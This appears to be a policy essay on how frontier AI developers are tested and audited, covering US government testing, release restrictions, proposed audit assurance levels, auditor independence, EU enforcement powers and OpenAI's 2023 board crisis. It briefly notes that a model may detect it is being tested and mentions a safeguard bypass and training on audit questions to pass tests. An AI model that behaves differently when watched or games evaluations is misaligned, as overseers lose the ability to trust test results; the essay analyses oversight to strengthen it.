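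Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed how outsiders tested the most advanced models up to December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. When developers gave more, they negotiated each contract individually and rarely made the terms public. They could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and some didn't name the evaluators they had used. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so one that published a harsh report might not be invited back.

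Testers need to talk to the developer. A model may fail at a hacking task only because the testers gave it the wrong tools, and the engineers who built the model are most likely to notice. The developer also knows whether the version being tested is the one customers will get. Testing without notifying the company may not be enough to show how a model normally behaves, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

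### Testing by the US government

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has no general power to demand a model, so it works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that it had also updated the 2024 agreements.

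NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which showed testers what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Testers couldn't have learned this from the public product. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

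Brundage and colleagues describe cases in which CAISI and its British counterpart, working with developers, found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. But CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government and is tasked with helping companies test and improve their products. Officials who do both jobs have a reason to keep the companies happy, and outsiders can't judge whether this affects the findings without reading them.

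In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new executive order on AI. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

CAISI has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers. That doesn't justify withholding everything. CAISI could still publish which risks it tested, how long it had to test them, what access it got and whether the developer fixed what it found. If it publishes nothing, the hospitals and banks that may buy the model won't know how it did, even though the government and the company will.

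### Holding back releases without stating the criteria

Also in June 2026, the US government restricted two of the most capable American models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes what happened with the first, Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June. On 12 June the government barred non-US citizens from using it and the related Mythos model, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from searching for software weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone. It called the flaw narrow and argued that the model gave attackers no more help than other public models did. It then worked with officials on a system to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, and the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

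In the second case, officials acted before the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would go along with the request but didn't want it as a long-term arrangement.

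OpenAI had many opportunities to talk to the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

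OpenAI had no published standard to meet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, complained that the White House would decide case by case what companies could release, to whom and when. Anthropic asked for a shared framework for judging how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is, and for officials to apply the same standards to everyone. OpenAI wanted a process it could repeat for later models.

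Officials can keep the test questions secret and still tell the developer what counts as failing. Suppose they announce that a model will fail if, with its safeguards on, it helps a moderately skilled attacker break into more than five of 100 test systems within a day, but they don't reveal which systems. The developer can't prepare for those 100 in particular, but if testers report that the attacker broke into nine, the developer can argue that four of those nine had no working defences or that the attacker was an expert. If officials say only that the model is too capable, the developer has nothing specific to answer, however many meetings it attends. Giving it the test questions wouldn't fix this, because it still wouldn't know what result counts as failing.

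The White House's account of the GPT-5.6 case made a formal hearing even less likely. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. On that view, the government had made no decision, so it didn't have to give reasons and OpenAI had nothing to appeal. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's model off the market, so it could reasonably have treated the request as more than a suggestion.

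Officials had some excuse. They were facing a new kind of capability, and the 60 days that the executive order gave agencies to design a testing framework hadn't passed. A short delay without settled criteria may be better than releasing a dangerous model while a committee drafts them. This excuse weakens with each release. The administration later planned to show the framework only to participating companies, which addressed the complaint about hearing for those companies but not for the public. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on 9 September, urged him to publish the framework.

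Some critics wanted clearer criteria, but David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected to restricting access at all because he thought it would endanger America's lead, Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Publishing the criteria wouldn't satisfy him, but it would let him and others argue over whether those criteria were too strict.

### Four levels of assurance

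Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by private organisations under public supervision. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly report that the public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but miss that engineers inside the company use a stronger version without that safeguard. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the audit.

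The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate deception | $300,000 to $600,000 |
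| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
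| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and physical sites, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. They read its documents, interview key staff and run their own tests, but they can't find out whether it has another model it didn't mention. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests to check the results, and compare what staff say in interviews with the written policy. At AAL-3, they watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases where even someone determined to cheat must not succeed, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

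Consultation is part of every assurance level, but auditors depend on it less at higher levels. At AAL-1, the main evidence that a company has no other large training runs is its own statement. At AAL-3, auditors can compare that statement with records of the company's computing use. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects account for 60, the company has to explain the other 40.

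Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon, but were uncertain about both.

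Regular unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4. That seems late, given how much Las Vegas restaurants could fix in about an hour. Some surprise checks don't need sophisticated technology or a multi-year contract. An auditor at AAL-2 could arrive without warning to check whether staff follow the rules on who may copy a model, or to interview engineers before managers have briefed them. The company would have to agree to such visits in advance, but wouldn't know when they would happen. A developer might refuse because a surprise visitor could see trade secrets, but auditors at this level already see confidential material under legal safeguards.

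AAL-2 does include one check that needs no visit. Auditors record statistical patterns in the answers of the model they tested, then look for the same patterns in the product customers are using. If the patterns differ, the company may have changed the model after the audit. Auditors could collect the second set of answers through ordinary accounts, so the company would not know which customers were auditors. Road tests of Volkswagen's cars similarly showed whether the laboratory results held for the cars people drove.

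The four levels are a proposal, and no one has yet shown that audits at the higher levels make AI safer. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or sell related services, so they could gain if audits became routine. But the paper also states what each level can't detect, and someone selling audits would have less reason to publicise those limits.

### Keeping test questions private

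Auditors often have to send their questions to the developer's computers, where the company could record them. Suppose an auditor asks a model 400 dangerous questions and it answers 80 that it should have refused. If the developer trains the model to refuse those 80, it will pass the same test perfectly next time, although it might still answer nearly 80 of 400 new dangerous questions. An engineer could cause this unintentionally by training the model on its past failures without knowing that some came from the audit.

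Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions and answers without the auditor's consent. Auditors can partly check this by adding "canary" data to the test material, such as a meaningless string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, the test material has probably got into its training data. A model's failure to complete it doesn't show that the company kept its promise, because the company could have removed the string and trained on everything else.

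A more reliable method is to run the tests where the developer can't watch. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, lets the auditor test the model without seeing its weights and keeps the questions hidden from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit developer of privacy tools, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

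Auditors should also choose their own methods and measures of success instead of confirming that the company's tests came out as it claimed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. This prevents an auditor from lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result. Auditors don't need to show the developer this document, since they could leave it with an oversight body until the test is over.

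### Correcting a draft without rewriting it

Auditors would consult companies again after drafting their findings. At fixed points, a company could correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditors missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors would record the company's objections and, where appropriate, publish them with the auditors' answers. If the two sides still disagreed, they would go to arbitration or a similar process that couldn't hold up the whole audit.

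Suppose a draft audit reports that a model helped with 30 of 100 simulated attacks, and the developer replies that the testers used a version from before its latest safeguards. The auditors can check the version number, rerun the tests and report that the current model helped with 12. Australian nursing-home inspectors did something similar when they went back for more evidence after staff disputed a rating. If the developer also asks the auditors to describe the risk as "moderate" instead of "serious", it hasn't given them a fact to check, but they can print the request alongside their reasons for refusing it.

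Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to cooperate, and companies to be able to fix problems before the results come out. Such repairs make the product safer, which is the purpose of the audit. But if the final report gives only the post-repair figure of 12, readers won't learn that the company had been ready to release a model that helped with 30, and they might wrongly conclude that the company's own checks work well. Auditors could avoid this by publishing both figures with the date of the repair.

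A company might also try to influence the findings by withholding evidence. The proposal borrows a rule from financial auditing, under which auditors who can't get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. If a company refused to share safety records without a good reason, an AI auditor would assume they might contain unfavorable evidence and would say so. The company could still withhold the records, but it would get a worse report.

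### Who chooses the auditor under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
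2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord on AI standards is voluntary and creates no new regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies can police each other only if they can see what the others are doing, and none of the four layers involves a company showing its audits to a competitor.

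The companies agreed dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

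Each company hires its own auditor and would normally pay it too. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who greatly underreported pollution until researchers changed the arrangement. The order of the deadlines adds to the problem, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards in place. The company writes those standards itself, so it could choose both its auditor and the standards it is audited against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

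Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then report that they work. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but readers can check the accord for the omissions she describes.

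Auditors find it harder to stay independent when they have few clients. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories, charged them equally and had no other work would get about 17% of its income from each. If it audited only two, it would get half from each. A large accounting firm would not have this problem, but it may need to hire people who understand AI models.

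Brundage and colleagues argue that paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because auditors may still hope for next year's contract. The group wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but the six companies must hire auditors under the existing arrangement by the same date. Without a new law, the companies could still adopt most of the Gujarat package by paying into a common fund, letting someone outside the industry assign auditors by lottery, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

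In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded by the industry. Collective funding can keep auditors from being paid directly by the companies they audit. The body's independence depends on who appoints its leaders, who sets its budget and whether a company can stop paying after a bad report. The PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors in the US, gets most of its money from fees on public companies and brokers, but the fees are compulsory, and a government agency appoints its board and approves its budget. If three AI companies provided most of a voluntary body's money, each could threaten to leave, much as companies threatened not to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

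### Enforcement under the EU AI Act

The EU doesn't have to rely on a developer's consent. Three articles of its AI Act give the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over providers of general-purpose models. Together, these powers resemble the ones it has in competition cases, but they don't include unannounced inspections of a company's premises.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a provider is obeying the Act. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office can choose to start a "structured dialogue" with the company. This could save both sides time, for instance if the Office doesn't know which records exist. A formal request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.

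Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either to check the provider's compliance when the documents don't settle it or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Here too it may first talk to the company, this time about its internal testing and safeguards.

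Article 94 gives the provider procedural rights by applying a section of the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. Before taking a measure against the provider, officials must normally give it at least ten working days to respond, and they must state the exact grounds for the measure. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The developers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could have benefited from a similar requirement for officials in Washington to state their grounds.

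Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of the three articles lets officials arrive unannounced, as they can in competition cases. When the Office requests access, it tells the provider what it is investigating and how long the provider has to comply. The provider could use that time to strengthen the model's safeguards before handing it over. The Office could reduce this risk by asking for the versions that customers used on particular past dates, and by testing the public product through ordinary accounts before sending the request. Neither step would help much with a model that the provider uses only internally.

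### Evaluators who stay and inspectors who visit

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Another proposal would have a team inspect a lab's whole organisation, not only one of its models.

Resident evaluators solve much of the problem of notice because they are already on site. If engineers switch off a safeguard, a resident evaluator may hear about it the same day. Resident evaluators also learn whom to ask and which documents are missing, which evaluators visiting for two weeks might never discover. They have a better chance of keeping up when a company is developing several models at once and producing new versions every few weeks.

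A resident evaluator at an AI company may come to share the company's outlook. US bank supervisors have faced a similar risk, because they have long kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were often too deferential to the banks, and one supervisor told him that capture had begun within three weeks. An evaluator at an AI company might be even more susceptible, since the company could offer her a job at several times her government salary.

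A visiting team has less time to befriend the company's staff and can compare one company with another. Inspecting the whole lab would also make it harder for the company to steer the team towards its best-behaved model, which Brundage and colleagues warn about. But the team would see nothing between visits, and a company that knew the dates could postpone a risky experiment or finish it early. Things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, would probably look the same on an announced visit as on any other day, but access to the model weights would be worth checking without notice.

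An oversight body could combine resident evaluators with surprise inspections. The residents could follow daily decisions and move to a different company every few years. A separate team could inspect the whole lab without warning the company or the residents, and check the work of both. A resident who had begun to overlook problems would then have reason to worry about what the inspectors would find. This would cost more than either method alone, and it would need a statute, because a company is unlikely to volunteer for it.

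### What a board can learn from inside

Boards of directors have more authority over an AI company than any outside auditor, since they can dismiss its chief executive. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the managers they supervise. A standard way to reduce that dependence is to have internal auditors examine the company's controls and report directly to the board.

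*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal audit might work at a frontier developer. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Tests of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but their findings go out of date fastest and they are the most likely to delay a release. Reviews of decision-making cost least, and their findings stay current longest. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assign responsibility for checking how they manage serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

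Internal auditors could carry out surprise checks more easily than outsiders because they already have passes and accounts, but they would be checking their own colleagues. Gomez and colleagues note earlier concerns that such auditors would struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Internal auditors' reports also help only if the board can act on them, and OpenAI's board found it difficult to act in 2023.

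### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, who was also a director, as chief executive without warning. The board's duty was to the mission of the non-profit that then controlled the company. It explained only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, found out shortly before the public did.

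Helen Toner, one of the four, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They were sure that if Altman suspected anything, he would do all he could to undermine the board before it could vote, so they gave him no warning and told almost nobody except their lawyers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, later testified that he had a similar fear.

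Secrecy helped the directors remove Altman, but it left them with almost no support afterwards. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. By the following Wednesday Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Toner, left the board.

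OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct didn't require it to. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. They also criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors who commissioned the review had taken over as part of the deal to bring him back, and the public has seen only the summary, so the review isn't a neutral verdict on who was right.

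The criticism about the hearing is convincing even for someone who shares Toner's view of Altman. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the board's three independent directors, drawing heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He later testified that he hadn't checked some of its claims with the people concerned. Given a hearing, Altman might have shown that some of the claims were wrong. If he had no good answer, the directors could have told employees what they had asked him and what he had failed to explain. Instead, they had little to tell employees beyond a phrase about candour.

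Toner's fear was reasonable too, since Altman did rally employees and investors as soon as he could. Warning him, though, carried a different risk from warning a restaurant. He couldn't easily have changed the documents the directors already had, but he might have removed the directors before they could decide. Secrecy delayed his fight with them by only a few days, because he was going to hear about his dismissal anyway.

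OpenAI's board could have separated the investigation from the decision. It could have gathered documents and quietly interviewed a few witnesses, then suspended Altman on full pay, given him the main allegations and heard his answer within a week, with an outside lawyer present. Employees might still have revolted against a suspension, but they would at least have been waiting for a decision that the board had promised to explain, and Microsoft would have had a reason to wait too.
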